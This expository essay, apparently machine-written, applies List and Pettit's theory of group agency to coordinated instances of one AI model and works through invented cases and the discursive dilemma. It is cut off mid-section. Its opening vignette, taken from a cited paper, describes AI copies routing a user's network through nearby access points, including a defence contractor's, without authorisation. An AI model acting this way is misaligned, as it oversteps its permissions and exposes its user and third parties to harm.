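# Group Agency and Coordinated Instances of One AI Model

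## What an AI instance is and what a group agent is

Group agency is the capacity of an organised collection of individuals, such as a company, a court or a state, to act as an agent in its own right. On this view, a company can have beliefs and aims of its own, which can differ from those of the people who work there. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit gave a leading account of the idea in *Group Agency* (2011), which deals mainly with groups of people. Developers now run many copies of one AI model on a single job. The copies divide the work, exchange messages and combine their results, which raises the question of whether a collection of programs can also be a group agent.

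Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, imagine a case set in 2030. Claude, an AI model from the company Anthropic, offers through a phone app to speed up a user's slow home internet connection, and the user accepts. Claude starts seventeen copies of itself. Some measure the network and others consult a service that runs on another company's model, while a cluster of small, cheap models probes the router. Three months later the FBI visits the user, because the home network has been running through nearby access points, including a defence contractor's. One of the AIs approved the routing, but the user cannot find out which. The Claudes could be counted as one agent, since they start out as identical copies, or as "18 separate agents" (the seventeen copies and the original), each with its own task and memory. List and Pettit's work suggests a third possibility, that the eighteen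 might together form an agent, as a company does, while each remains an agent too.

The technique is real, though the date is fictional. Arbel and colleagues note that the developer of Kimi K2.5, a model already in use, advertises swarms of up to 100 subagents.

### Weights, context and instance

A language model is a very large mathematical function. Training sets the numbers inside it, called weights, and developers normally freeze them before release. The function takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of one). A program draws one token, adds it to the text and runs the function again. The input text is called the context, and it includes the instructions, the conversation so far, the results of tools such as a web search, and the model's own earlier output. An instance is one running copy of the model with its own context.

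Calling instances "copies" is imprecise. An operator can serve many instances from a single set of weights in a computer's memory, and one conversation may move between chips in different parts of the world, as Arbel and colleagues point out. Context, rather than hardware, therefore distinguishes one instance from another.

Given a context c, a model with weights θ produces a probability distribution p(· | c, θ) over the next token. Two instances of one model have the same θ, but each has its own c. If their contexts are identical, so are their distributions, apart from small numerical noise in the hardware. The tokens can still differ, because the program draws them at random. Once they differ, the contexts differ too, and the instances' later outputs will usually diverge.

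The instances share everything that training put into the weights, including general knowledge, command of languages, habits of response, and a tendency to be careful or rash. They do not share what each has read since it started, the task it received, or the conclusions it has reached. Their permissions can also differ, since a developer may let one instance change files and another only read them. If one of the seventeen finds a faulty cable, the finding is only in its own context, and the other sixteen continue as before until a person or a program passes them the text.

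Developers have built several ways for instances to share information. An orchestrator is an instance that assigns tasks to other instances, called its subagents, and combines their results. The orchestrator usually writes a short description of the task, which becomes the start of the subagent's context. The subagent then sends back a report that leaves out most of what it read. Shared memory is a file or database that several instances can read and write.

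When an orchestrator starts "a copy of itself", it may thus give the new instance the same weights and a nearly empty context, or it may duplicate its own context too. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), a report by researchers mostly at Google DeepMind, lists exact copying among the advantages of digital over biological intelligence, and stresses that the copy includes the system's memory state, its "lifetime experience", as well as its code. Even identical twins do not share their memories. Instances with a duplicated context begin with the same information and instructions, then diverge as each works on its own part. Instances with fresh contexts share the weights and whatever the orchestrator wrote to them. Anyone who argues from "they are all the same model" has to specify which kind of copy they mean.

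### Three conditions of agency

List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, restates the definition of an agent that he and Pettit used in 2011. An agent is an entity, within some environment, that meets at least three conditions:

- It has representational states, which encode how things are. These play the part of beliefs.
- It has motivational states, which encode how it would like things to be. These play the part of desires or goals.
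- It can act on its surroundings under the guidance of both kinds of state, pursuing its goals in the light of its beliefs.

List gives the example of a person who believes there is tea in the kitchen, wants some, and goes there to get it. For a company, the representational state might be a sales forecast that the board has adopted, and the motivational state a profit target. The company's capacity to act lies in the procedures by which managers order stock and hire staff based on both. An AI instance working on the home network may have a test result in its context indicating that the router's channel is congested, an instruction to raise the speed, and a tool that switches the channel. If it calls the tool because of the result and the instruction, it fits the pattern.

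An instance's states come from the model's weights and from its own context. All seventeen instances get the same general picture of how routers work from the weights, but only one has the test result in its context. Goals divide in a similar way. Arbel and colleagues trace an AI's objectives to training, standing instructions from the developer, requests from the user and accumulated memories. Two instances of one model therefore share many but not all of their motivational states, and how many they share depends on how the orchestrator set them up.

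None of the three conditions requires a brain or consciousness. List and Pettit's book opens with the example of a robot, which Pettit (2023) uses again in *Five elements of group agency*. The robot's goal is to put fallen cups and bottles upright on a table. It scans the table, registers the size, position and distance of any fallen object, and adjusts its movements accordingly. Pettit contrasts it with a sunflower, which reliably turns to follow the sun but is not an agent, because an agent must be able to pursue its goal across significantly different circumstances. By that measure, a chatbot instance that answers one question and stops is a weak candidate for agency, while an instance that works for hours with tools and changes its approach when one fails is a much better one.

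### Three standards of rationality

An entity whose beliefs bore no relation to the evidence or to its conduct would hardly count as an agent, even if it nominally met the three conditions. List and Pettit therefore add standards for how well an agent functions. Its attitudes (their word for beliefs and desires) should fit the facts, one another, and its actions.

| Standard | Person | Company | AI instance |
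|---|---|---|---|
| Attitudes fit the facts | Opens the tin, finds it empty, and stops believing that there is tea | Lowers its forecast when the sales reports come in below it | Drops the claim that a fault is fixed when a test shows the fault again |
| Attitudes fit one another | Does not believe both that the tin is empty and that there is tea in it | Does not budget for falling sales while it plans a factory on the assumption of rising ones | Does not rely on a file in one step of a plan after deleting it in an earlier step |
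| Attitudes fit action | Wants tea, believes it is in the kitchen, and goes there | Having decided to recall a product, stops shipping it | Having concluded that a network is off limits, does not connect to it |

Groups have the most trouble with the middle row. A person with inconsistent beliefs has made a mistake somewhere, but a committee that decides by majority vote can reach inconsistent judgments even when every member is consistent. This result is known as the discursive dilemma.

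An agent can fail occasionally and still count as an agent. Pettit's robot may misjudge where a bottle lies in bad lighting, or knock a glass off the table. Pettit requires reliability only in normal circumstances, and few people or firms could meet a stricter standard. The same allowance has to apply to AI instances, which sometimes state falsehoods with confidence or lose track of a long plan.

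Pauer-Studer (2016), in *A Constitutive Account Of Group Agency*, argues that the three conditions describe only the mechanics of agency. On her view, an agent also reflects on whether it has a reason to act on a desire, guided by norms and principles it identifies with. The robot's program turns inputs into movements, but the robot did not choose that program, and it has beliefs and desires only in a metaphorical sense. List and Pettit bring in reasoning and critical reflection later in their book, but Pauer-Studer objects that they add these to a functional definition that has no room for them.

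Pauer-Studer's objection has force against the robot. It is harder to judge whether it applies to an AI instance, which can write a paragraph weighing its instructions against a principle and then act in line with that paragraph. Someone who shares her view will ask whether the paragraph is reflection or merely more output. List calls anything that meets the three conditions an intentional agent and reserves the term "moral agent" for something more demanding. These functional conditions are enough for counting the agents in the story of the seventeen copies, since one can check them against contexts, procedures and behaviour. Pauer-Studer's objection matters more when the question is who deserves blame.

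### Four answers to the question

List gives an argument from explanation for taking talk of a company's beliefs literally, rather than as shorthand for the beliefs of its managers. Economists model firms, and scholars of international relations model states, as agents with goals, and they cannot otherwise make sense of how these bodies behave. If we must credit an entity with some property to explain its behaviour, we have a provisional reason to think it really has that property, much as physicists have reason to believe in electromagnetic fields. The argument covers only collections whose behaviour the agent model helps explain, which excludes the pedestrians now on a street.

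There are four possible answers for the seventeen copies and their orchestrator: only the whole is an agent, only the parts are, both are, or neither is.

The eighteen instances may be an aggregate, a collection whose behaviour one can describe fully by adding up what each member does separately. If the orchestrator gives each of the other seventeen a different radio channel to test and then lists their readings, the group's behaviour is little more than those separate tests and the list.

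The instances may be engaged in joint action, in which several agents act together on a shared plan but agency stays with each of them. List's examples are workers on strike and villagers who cooperate to provide a public good. Pettit's is a group of strangers on a beach who form a human chain to reach a drowning child. Instances that agree over a message channel which of them will restart the router, and when, might also be engaged in joint action.

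Coordinated instances of one AI model may be a group agent, which is an organised collection, such as a company, that has its own representations and goals and acts on them. To be a group agent, even instances that cooperated well would need a procedure that turned their separate findings into a single judgment of the collection, and that judgment would have to guide what the collection did next.

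Or the instances may be a single distributed agent, whose parts run in several places and are not agents themselves. The nearest comparison in Pettit's essay is the living organism, an agent made up of cells that are not agents. He also describes ant colonies and beehives, whose members are agents but contribute to the whole more or less mechanically, with no discretion over their part. A subagent that runs one search, returns the result and closes down is something like a cell. A subagent that plans for several hours and can decline an instruction is not, so the right description may vary between systems, or within a single job as it goes on.

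### Group agents in *From AGI to ASI*

Genewein and colleagues apply List and Pettit's theory directly to AI in a report on how AGI might develop into ASI, or superintelligence. In the report, AGI means a system with roughly median human ability on most cognitive tasks, and ASI means a system that can outperform tens of thousands of coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years. In one of the four possible routes they describe, many AGI systems could coordinate to form "Group Agents", such as fully automated corporations, with representational and motivational states distinct from those of their members. Designers might build these groups deliberately, or the groups might emerge from markets in AI services.

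The argument draws an analogy with human organisations. A research institute can solve problems that no single scientist could, because its members divide the labour and bring different skills. A collection of AI systems could do the same, and could grow much faster because more computing power allows more instances. It could also be more centralised. Human organisations need layers of management because people take in information slowly, whereas an AI chief executive could in effect talk to every employee.

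Genewein and colleagues write that collectives of AGI systems could be highly coordinated in their goals and that, in the extreme case, the members "may be copies and instances of a single base agent". This remark is about how closely copies could coordinate, and it does not establish that a collection of them would have beliefs and goals of its own. It could even suggest the opposite, since members with identical goals leave less room for the states "distinct from their constituents" that make the group agent interesting. Elsewhere, Genewein and colleagues describe a single ASI as possibly consisting of millions of instances acting in parallel, which is closer to a distributed single agent. They say they set the bar for ASI high partly to avoid having to distinguish individuals from collectives.

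They are also cautious about what copies would gain by working together. Human groups seem to owe their collective intelligence to parallel work and to the diversity that comes with specialisation. Copies of one model can plainly work in parallel, but how far a homogeneous collection, perhaps with different prompts or contexts, could achieve that diversity is, they write, "an open research question". In their view, specialisation among today's AI collectives is often superficial, with a generalist model simply given a different prompt, and the gains often come from parallel work alone.

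That open question is about intelligence, not agency. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) distinguishes research on collective intelligence, which mainly studies how well a group solves problems, from research on collective agency, which studies whether the group forms a unified agent. A badly run company is an agent even though it solves problems poorly, and a thousand instances that each check one page of a long document may do excellent work without forming an agent. Evidence that many copies outperform one would therefore not settle whether the copies amount to a group agent.

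Records of AI agents at work already raise the question of whether such agents can form a group agent. *The Hermon Moment* (2026) studies a message board where AI agents passed assignments to one another and settled on conventions that later agents treated as binding. One agent was a major coordinator but not the author of the whole project. The study does not claim that the board met all the criteria of corporate agency, since philosophical accounts of group agency generally require much more than coordination.

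## How a group agent differs from an aggregate and from joint action

The AI agents in *The Hermon Moment* coordinated through a message board. Villagers who build a well together coordinate too, and List does not count them as a group agent. Crediting a collection with beliefs and goals of its own takes a further reason, and List looks for it in explanation. His argument has two premises, which one can call the explanation premise and the reality premise:

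- **Explanation premise:** we cannot make sense of how certain organised collectives behave unless we ascribe agency to them.
- **Reality premise:** if we cannot explain an entity's behaviour without ascribing some property to it, we have a provisional justification for assuming that it really has that property.
- **Conclusion:** we have a provisional justification for assuming that these collectives really are agents.

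The explanation premise is partly an empirical claim about the social sciences and partly a claim about their methods. List points out that a profit-maximising firm may fit the economists' model of a self-interested, rational agent better than any human being does, and that scholars often model the Cold War as a game between the United States and the Soviet Union. Disagreement within the group does not invalidate such explanations. An analyst can predict a company's next bid from its aims even when its board is split over the merger.

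The reality premise comes from a principle that philosophers call the naturalistic ontological attitude. It says that we should accept the existence of whatever is indispensable to our best scientific theories of a domain. This justification is provisional, because theories change and there may be a special reason to distrust one of them.

Aggregates and joint actions do not satisfy the explanation premise, because the members' own aims and beliefs are enough to explain what happens. List's critics think that firms and states do not satisfy it either, or that satisfying it proves less than he thinks.

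### Can the members explain everything?

Talk of group agents might be a fiction, and Pettit has distinguished three forms the fiction could take. *Groups as fictional agents* (Moen, 2023) sets out these forms and defends them against Pettit.

When a newspaper reports that a party wants lower taxes, it may mean only that most of the party's members do. Group agency is then an expressive fiction, a short way of talking about individuals. Pettit accepts this reading for some cases, such as the bond market and the electorate. Group agency can also be a pragmatic fiction, in which the group's attitudes are really those of whoever speaks for it. A dictatorship is the clearest example, but the seventeenth-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes extended the idea to assemblies by treating the voice of the majority as the voice of all. The third form, the theoretical fiction, is a model that scholars use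 to predict a group's behaviour without believing that the group is an agent.

Pettit's reply to the expressive and pragmatic readings is that a group cannot always borrow its attitudes from its members. The discursive dilemma is the reason. When majority votes contradict one another, a group that has to act must settle on judgments that few of its members hold, or none, and Pettit concludes that these judgments belong to the group itself. How a group comes by its voice therefore matters a great deal in telling real group agents from pretenders. Pettit later listed five elements of group agency:

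- purposive flexibility, or pursuing a goal as circumstances change;
- the acquiescence of individual members;
- the authorising of a voice that speaks for the group;
- the construction of that voice;
- a capacity for commitment.

Strangers who form a human chain to save a child share a goal and cooperate, but they have no procedure for speaking as a group and nothing that could bind them to any future action.

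An orchestrator that collects reports from its subagents and then decides everything alone is a close counterpart to Hobbes's dictator. In such a system, "the swarm concluded that the router is faulty" means that the orchestrator concluded it. The instances work as a team, but the team's beliefs are those of one member, and the pragmatic fiction describes them accurately.

Moen accepts that majority votes can conflict and that a group may end up with judgments its members reject, but he denies that the group therefore controls its own judgments. Someone decides which questions come to a vote, and that person can often determine the result by choosing the questions. Voters can also manipulate the result by misreporting what they think. Social choice theorists, who study how groups turn individual opinions into decisions, proved in the 1970s that when there are three or more possible outcomes,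 every non-dictatorial procedure is open to this manipulation.

One of Moen's examples can be adapted to a factory. Three managers must decide whether to shut a plant, and they vote separately on whether a valve is leaking and whether a leak would justify a shutdown. All three believe that the valve is leaking. Two of them oppose a shutdown and cannot be sure how the others will vote, so they vote that there is no leak. The group therefore officially denies something that every member believes. The managers' motives readily explain this result, but an analyst who treats the group as an agent has to call it a baffling mistake about plain evidence. In another paper, Moen uses strategic interaction between members to challenge the claim that ascribing agency to groups helps us predict them.

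The factory example shows that some group behaviour makes sense only at the level of members, but it does not show that all of it does. Moen writes that we can understand an outcome as the agenda setter's construction whichever way it goes. This is a strength but also a weakness, because if we infer the members' preferences from the result, the explanation will fit any result. It needs independent evidence of what the members wanted.

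The objection also depends on members having ends of their own. Ten instances of one model with the same instructions have little reason to deceive one another about a valve. If a developer gave them rival goals, such as telling one to protect the budget and another to protect safety, Moen's analysis would apply to them as it does to managers. In either case, someone could still control the agenda, because a developer or an orchestrator usually writes the questions that the instances answer. Moen's argument is then a reason to examine whoever wrote the questions rather than the instances that voted.

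Spiegel (2026), in *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals*, goes further than Moen. She argues that the appeal to conflicting votes in List and Pettit's 2011 book is circular. If the members' votes contradict one another, she argues, the natural conclusion is that they have failed to form a collective view. They may still accept some outcome, but their acceptance is a fact about individuals. List and Pettit describe the group's attitudes as supervening on the members' contributions, meaning that the group's attitudes cannot change unless those contributions do. Spiegel objects that this relation can hold only if a group agent already exists, so it cannot show that one does.

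Spiegel's own account draws on the psychologist Michael Tomasello, who argues that humans cooperate because individuals evolved the capacity to form common goals. On his view, people learn to hunt together, each knowing the other's role, and in larger groups everyone learns the conventions that strangers can be expected to follow. Spiegel reads Tomasello's "we" as an abbreviation that could always be replaced with a longer description of individuals.

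The philosopher Kirk Ludwig defends a reductive view with a different argument, about action. A primitive action, such as moving a finger, is one that an agent performs without doing it through another action. A company signs a contract only through a person who signs it. Groups therefore perform no primitive actions, and Ludwig infers that, strictly speaking, they perform no actions at all. He accepts that people do things together, sometimes without intending to, but holds that only individuals are agents. If he is right, no collection of AI instances could act, however its designers organised it, because anything it seemed to do would be some instance's tool call.

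List agrees that a group cannot act unless some of its members do. He denies that this makes the group's action theirs, since a member may contribute to it unwittingly or only as a cog in the organisation. His disagreement with Ludwig depends on whether an agent must have at least some actions that no other agent performs for it. Ludwig's view depends on this requirement, which is not among List's three conditions.

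### From a useful model to a real agent

Spiegel compares group agency with thermodynamics. The gas laws are far simpler than a description of every particle, but physicists can reduce them to statistical mechanics, which describes the particles. She thinks group agency is likewise a convenient summary, and that "opening up levels of lifeworld description does not lead to levels of existence".

The comparison is good, but it can also be used against her, because physicists who accept the reduction still think that gases have temperatures. They take temperature to be a real property that depends on the particles, and List thinks a firm's beliefs depend on its members in a broadly similar way. Much of the dispute is about what "indispensable" means. If it means that nobody could explain the firm through its members, even in principle, the explanation premise is very strong and probably false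 of firms. If it means that we would miss real patterns by looking only at the members, the premise is plausible, but the step from "indispensable" to "real" needs more support.

One objection to that step is that group agency may be a theoretical fiction. Moen notes that scholars of international relations may say that one country's "desire" to cut defence spending depends on its "beliefs" about a rival's plans, but usually do not think the country is an agent. This weakens List's appeal to the field, since he asks us to accept the ontology of theories whose users often do not accept it. Tollefsen (2002) supports List in *Collective intentionality and the social sciences*, arguing that some groups are literally intentional agents and that social scientists have good reason to accept explanations that ascribe intentional states to them.

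False theories can also predict well. For centuries, astronomers forecast the positions of planets using a system of circles that does not exist. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Intentionality* entry, explanatory power is still prima facie evidence that an ascription is not simply false. List concedes about as much with the word "provisional". The reality premise is best read as a default rule that holds until someone gives a specific reason to doubt the theory in question. A rival theory that explains the same things with fewer entities would be such a reason, so the case against the reality premise largely depends on the case against the explanation premise.

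List and Pettit say in their 2011 book that their arguments for the autonomy of groups are epistemological. They concern how hard it is to derive a group's attitudes from those of its members. Spiegel replies that our difficulty in doing this is not evidence of an entity beyond the members. She also thinks AI-assisted research could in principle describe more and more collective behaviour in terms of individuals, though the descriptions would become increasingly complex.

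A collection of AI instances is easier to observe than a company in one respect, because an operator can keep every message, tool call and context, which nobody can do for a company's staff. Even so, someone who has read the whole log may still need to attribute an attitude to the group, such as distrust of a supplier, to explain its behaviour or predict its next order.

Spiegel also rejects the argument that we need group agents in order to assign blame. Her example is the penalty of around five billion dollars that the American consumer-protection authority imposed on Facebook after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a firm collected users' data without their consent. The cost may fall on an employee who loses her job or on an investor, neither of whom knew anything about it. Whether or not she is right that only individuals ever bear a punishment, she is right that needing someone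 to blame is not evidence that a group agent exists.

### What being predictable shows

Pettit argues that if we succeed in interpreting a group as an agent, its agency is not a theoretical fiction. He relies on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, for whom anything "usefully and voluminously predictable from the intentional stance" is an intentional system. Taking the intentional stance means predicting a thing's behaviour by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires. This works for people and dogs, but not for volcanoes, which we predict better from physical causes.

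Strohmaier (2019), in *Two theories of group agency*, contrasts this position, interpretivism, with functionalism. An interpretivist holds that an entity has beliefs and desires if and only if an ideal observer, who knows everything about its outward behaviour, could predict that behaviour by ascribing them. A functionalist requires internal states that play the right causal roles. The belief that it is raining, for example, is a state that responds to evidence of rain and, together with a wish to stay dry, leads someone to take an umbrella. Strohmaier illustrates interpretivism with a library team that keeps returning books to their shelves. An observer ascribes to the team a desire for well-ordered books and correctly predicts that a book left on a table will go back to its place. For an interpretivist, if all such predictions come true, the ascription is true, however the team deliberated.

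Tollefsen is an interpretivist about groups. Her *Interpreting Organizations* adds that organisations have a rational point of view from which they deliberate and bear responsibility, which makes them interpretable and hence genuine agents. List (2021) disagrees with Dennett. He holds that an agent is anything that satisfies the three conditions, and that successful interpretation is good evidence that an entity satisfies them. Strohmaier reads the 2011 book as interpretivist, so List's later view appears to be more demanding than the book's, as Moen also observes.

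The two views can lead to different conclusions about AI instances. If a collection behaves as if it believed that a network is congested, an interpretivist needs to know only whether ascribing the belief predicts what the collection does across many situations. List would treat that predictive success as evidence of the belief, but would also ask whether some state of the collection encodes the congestion and guides its behaviour. Investigators could look for such a state in shared memory, the orchestrator's context or a file of adopted findings. If they found only ten separate instances, each with its own measurement, the behaviour would, on List's view, have been misleading evidence of a group belief.

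Outward behaviour can be hard to identify. Strohmaier suggests that a member's action counts as the group's outward behaviour only if it engages with something outside the group, so a command to a router is outward behaviour and a message from one instance to another is internal deliberation. His objection to interpretivism concerns groups that share all their members at all times. Two committees might consist of the same people, so that their outward behaviour overlaps, although the members know which decisions they made as which committee. An operator could easily produce such a case by having the same ten instances serve as both a security team and a purchasing team. The teams would differ in their records and procedures, which interpretivists set aside.

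*Explaining collective agency* defends a form of interpretivism whose central thesis is that an interpreter should not treat a collective agent as a black box, because the members' intentional states matter to the explanation. That seems the better advice for collections of instances, whose internal workings are unusually easy to inspect and whose shared weights can produce uniform behaviour without any organisation. A separate body of work addresses the harder problem of testing for agency formally from behaviour alone.

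### Three invented cases

Suppose a million people, in separate conversations, ask a chatbot when to book a flight, and every instance recommends Tuesday. Demand jumps on Tuesdays and fares rise. To an airline, it may look as though someone organised the customers.

The instances agree because they have a common cause. Write θ for the shared weights, cᵢ for the context of conversation i and yᵢ for the reply. If no conversation feeds into another, the probability of all the replies together is the product of their separate probabilities:

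P(y₁, …, yₙ | c₁, …, cₙ, θ) = P(y₁ | c₁, θ) × … × P(yₙ | cₙ, θ)

Once the weights and contexts are fixed, the reply in one conversation carries no information about the reply in another. This changes when instances coordinate, because some instance's context then contains what another instance wrote. To check for coordination, one can alter one reply and see whether any other changes, which does not happen among the million chats.

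Spiegel's example of people who run to the same shelter in a storm has the same structure. Each wants to stay dry, but they have no common intention to seek shelter. Unlike a storm, the weights are part of what produces each instance's behaviour, which is why some people may want to call the million chats one agent. That claim would have to rest on the weights, since no organisation connects the chats.

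The explanation premise decides this case. Treating the whole collection as one adviser with a firm opinion about Tuesdays gives an analyst the same predictions as ascribing the opinion to each instance. It would add something if some chats began to recommend Wednesday because others had filled the Tuesday flights, but unconnected chats cannot do that. Ludwig could say that the instances, if they are agents at all, raised the fares together, since on his view any random group whose members each do something also does something together. The collection could still be a mere aggregate. If the developer trained the model to favour Tuesdays, the agent whose goal explains the pattern is the developer's company.

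Suppose that ten instances have to find one letter in an archive of ten thousand. They agree over a message channel that each will read a thousand. Instance 7 finds that the handwriting in its share is poor and reports the delay, and two others take over half of its share. The instances' actions depend on each other and are not just similar, because the other two would have acted differently if instance 7 had not sent its message.

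The explanation premise still fails. Each instance has the plan in its context, along with its own share of the work and an expectation that the others will do theirs. These attitudes and the messages explain the whole search without any belief or goal held by the ten as a group. The search is a joint action. Philosophers disagree about what the members must intend in order to share an intention, but on List's view only the members are agents, whichever account is right.

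Joint action can still be a step towards group agency, and List says that organised collectives often rely on it. The ten instances might adopt a rule for turning conflicting reports into one finding and agree to act on that finding even when they individually doubt it. Townsend (2013), in *Being and Becoming in the Theory of Group Agency*, raises a puzzle about Pettit's view that individuals become a group agent by undertaking to reason as a collective. It is hard to see how they could take that step together unless they were already an agent. The puzzle is often less pressing for AI instances, because a developer can install the rule before any instance starts, but it still applies if the instances set up the organisation themselves.

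A hospital supply office staffed entirely by AI instances is a harder case. Some instances forecast demand, some review suppliers, and others place orders. Each runs for a few hours and is then replaced, occasionally by an instance of a different model. The office keeps a register of suppliers, and its rule is that a supplier loses its approval when two of three reviewers find its deliveries unreliable. In March, two reviewers find a glove manufacturer's deliveries unreliable. By June, every instance involved in that decision has shut down, and the office still buys its gloves from other manufacturers.

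The office has Pettit's five elements, or something close to them. It changes suppliers when one fails, and a buyer follows the register even if its own reading of the evidence differs. Under the rule, the reviewers construct a voice for the office from their separate findings. The office can also commit itself. When it promises to pay in sixty days, an instance that did not exist when the promise was made will make the payment.

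Direct inspection shows that this case meets List's three conditions. The register entry is a representational state, the instruction to keep the wards stocked is a motivational state, and the orders are actions guided by both. An interpretivist would reach the same conclusion from the pattern of orders alone.

The explanation premise is plausible, since no instance had both the belief and the goal from March to June, and we can use the sentence "the office considers the manufacturer unreliable" to predict orders that nobody has placed yet. Moen would look for someone in control, most obviously the developer who wrote the rule, but the developer had no opinion about gloves. Spiegel could give a longer explanation in which some instances wrote an entry and others later read it, and she would be right that nothing else happened.

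Whether the office is an agent depends on the reality premise. Someone who accepts it has a provisional reason to count the office as a group agent. Someone who thinks a pattern's usefulness doesn't make it real will call the office a theoretical fiction, and will have to explain why temperature isn't one too. The conclusion would change if one long-running orchestrator wrote every entry in the register and could overrule the reviewers, because the office's beliefs would then be the orchestrator's, just as a dictatorship's beliefs are the dictator's.

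## The discursive dilemma among copies of one model

The hospital supply office dropped a glove manufacturer because two of its three reviewers found the deliveries unreliable. Majority voting works well there because three reviewers answering one yes-or-no question always produce a majority. It can fail when a group votes on several questions and some answers constrain others. Legal scholars noticed the problem in courts, where a panel of judges often has to settle several issues to reach one verdict.

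### From courts to groups in general

Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager wrote about the problem from 1986 onwards. In an example from their 1993 paper, three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. By law, the defendant is liable if and only if there was a valid contract and the defendant's behaviour breached it. Judge 1 thinks there was a valid contract but the defendant did not breach it. Judge 2 thinks the defendant's behaviour would have breached such a contract, but no valid contract existed. Judge 3 thinks there was a valid contract and the defendant breached it.

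Each judge reasons correctly, and only Judge 3 finds the defendant liable. If the court counts votes on the verdict, the defendant is not liable by two to one. If it counts votes on each issue and then applies the law, it finds a valid contract and a breach, each by two to one, so the defendant is liable. Lawyers call this the doctrinal paradox.

List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, argued that the problem can affect any group that forms opinions on connected questions. They imagine three workers in an employee-owned company deciding whether to give up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. All three agree that the sacrifice makes sense only if the danger is serious, the guard would be effective and the loss of pay is bearable. Each worker doubts a different condition. Two of the three therefore accept each condition, yet all three oppose the sacrifice.

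The votes can also be months apart. List and Pettit describe a political party that promises lower taxes in January and higher defence spending in June, each time by majority vote. In September it has to decide whether to cut other spending, and the earlier votes limit what it can consistently say. The supply office is at greater risk of inconsistency than a party, because its reviewers are replaced every few hours. Unless a program copies the earlier decisions into the new reviewers' contexts, they will vote without knowing what the office has already committed to.

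List and Pettit call the general problem a discursive dilemma because a group's aim of reflecting its members' views on each issue can conflict with its aim of holding views that are rational when taken together.

### Three instances and two premises

Suppose that the office will switch to a new glove supplier only if its current manufacturer's deliveries are unreliable (p) and a rival can deliver enough gloves (q). Three instances of one model, A, B and C, review the evidence and judge p, q and the conjunction "p and q".

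| Instance | p | q | p and q |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| B | accepts | rejects | rejects |
| C | rejects | accepts | rejects |
| Majority | accepts | accepts | rejects |

Each instance's row of judgments is consistent, but the majority's row is not. A and B form the majority for p, and A and C form the majority for q, but only one of the three instances, A, accepts both.

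The register now contains three entries that cannot all be true. One instance that places orders may look up p and q, conclude that both are true, and switch to the rival. Another may look up the entry on the conjunction and stay with the old manufacturer. The office fails the standard that an agent's attitudes should be consistent, and its orders depend on which entries a buyer reads first.

Combining numerical estimates can produce the same kind of inconsistency. Dietrich and List (2026), in *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, imagine three experts who estimate a country's output per worker, its number of workers and its GDP. Each expert's GDP estimate is the product of their other two estimates. The median estimates are 106,000 euros per worker, 26 million workers and a GDP of 2,900 billion euros, but 106,000 times 26 million is 2,756 billion. Averages are inconsistent too,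 since the average output per worker times the average number of workers is 3,090 billion, while the average GDP estimate is about 3,016 billion. An orchestrator that combined its subagents' forecasts separately for each quantity could likewise return inconsistent figures.

### The theorem of 2002

Majority voting is one aggregation procedure, a rule that turns members' judgments into group judgments. List and Pettit proved that a class of these procedures has the same weakness.

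They consider a group of at least two members and a list of propositions on which everyone must judge. The list includes at least p, q, "p and q", and the negation of each. A judgment is all or nothing: a member accepts a proposition or does not, with no degrees of confidence. Three requirements define a rational set of judgments:

- **Completeness:** for every proposition on the list, the set contains either the proposition or its negation.
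- **Consistency:** the set never contains both a proposition and its negation.
- **Deductive closure:** the set contains every proposition on the list that follows logically from others in the set.

The theorem concerns procedures that meet three conditions:

- **Universal domain:** the procedure works for every possible combination of members' judgments, as long as each member's own set is complete, consistent and deductively closed.
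- **Anonymity:** the outcome stays the same if the members exchange their sets of judgments with one another, so no member's views have special weight.
- **Systematicity:** the group's judgment on a proposition depends only on which members accept that proposition, and it depends on them in the same way for every proposition.

The theorem is that no aggregation procedure satisfying universal domain, anonymity and systematicity always produces collective judgments that are complete, consistent and deductively closed.

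The proof begins with systematicity, which makes the group's judgment on a proposition depend only on which members accept it. Under anonymity, only the number of those members matters. If two propositions have equally many supporters, the group must therefore accept both or neither. Universal domain lets us choose any profile of rational members, and we choose one that makes this impossible.

**An even number of members.** Let half of them accept p and the other half accept its negation, "not p". The two propositions have equal support. If the group accepts both, it is inconsistent, and if it accepts neither, it is incomplete. (List and Pettit split the members over "p and q" instead, with the same result.)

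In a group of three members, A and B accept p, A and C accept q, and B and C accept that p and q are not both true. Each of the three propositions has two supporters, so the group must accept all of them or none.

If the group accepts all three propositions (p, q and "not both"), deductive closure requires it to accept "p and q" as well, which makes its judgments inconsistent. If it accepts none of the three, it must accept "p and q" to be complete, because it has not accepted "not both". But "p and q" entails p, so deductive closure requires the group to accept p, which contradicts the assumption that it accepts none of the three.

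**A larger odd number of members.** The argument for three members also applies to larger odd groups. We can form these by adding members to A, B and C in pairs. In each pair, one member accepts both p and q, adding one supporter to each, and the other rejects both, adding one supporter to "not both". The three propositions therefore still have equal support, with three supporters each in a group of five and four each in a group of seven.

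The proof applies to majority rule and also to rules that require two thirds of the votes or all of them. If the office accepted only what every reviewer accepted, the profile of A, B and C would leave it with no view on p, q or their conjunction.

The theorem's conclusion also holds for real members, who are less rational than it assumes. A procedure that must handle every combination of judgments, including those of confused members, must still handle the combinations in the proof. This matters for language models because their instances sometimes contradict themselves within a single answer.

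Anonymity suits copies of one model quite well, because an operator who starts ten identical reviewers has no obvious reason to favour one of them. Universal domain does too, because the operator usually cannot know in advance how the reviewers will disagree. Systematicity is more open to doubt. List and Pettit themselves call it demanding, since it forbids a group from treating some propositions as reasons for others. A judge might say, for example, that a court should settle whether there was a contract before it settles liability. Under the theorem, any procedure must give up one of the three conditions or accept less than full rationality.

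### How often the dilemma would arise

The theorem shows only that every such procedure fails for at least one combination of judgments. A developer could ignore these combinations if they were very rare. In *Complex Collective Decisions and the Probability of Collective Inconsistencies*, List (2002) worked out how likely they are under majority voting.

Leaving ties aside, the dilemma arises exactly when more than half of the members accept p, more than half accept q, and fewer than half accept both. List assumes that the probability of holding each of the four consistent sets of judgments (both premises, only p, only q, neither) is the same for every member, and that the members judge independently.

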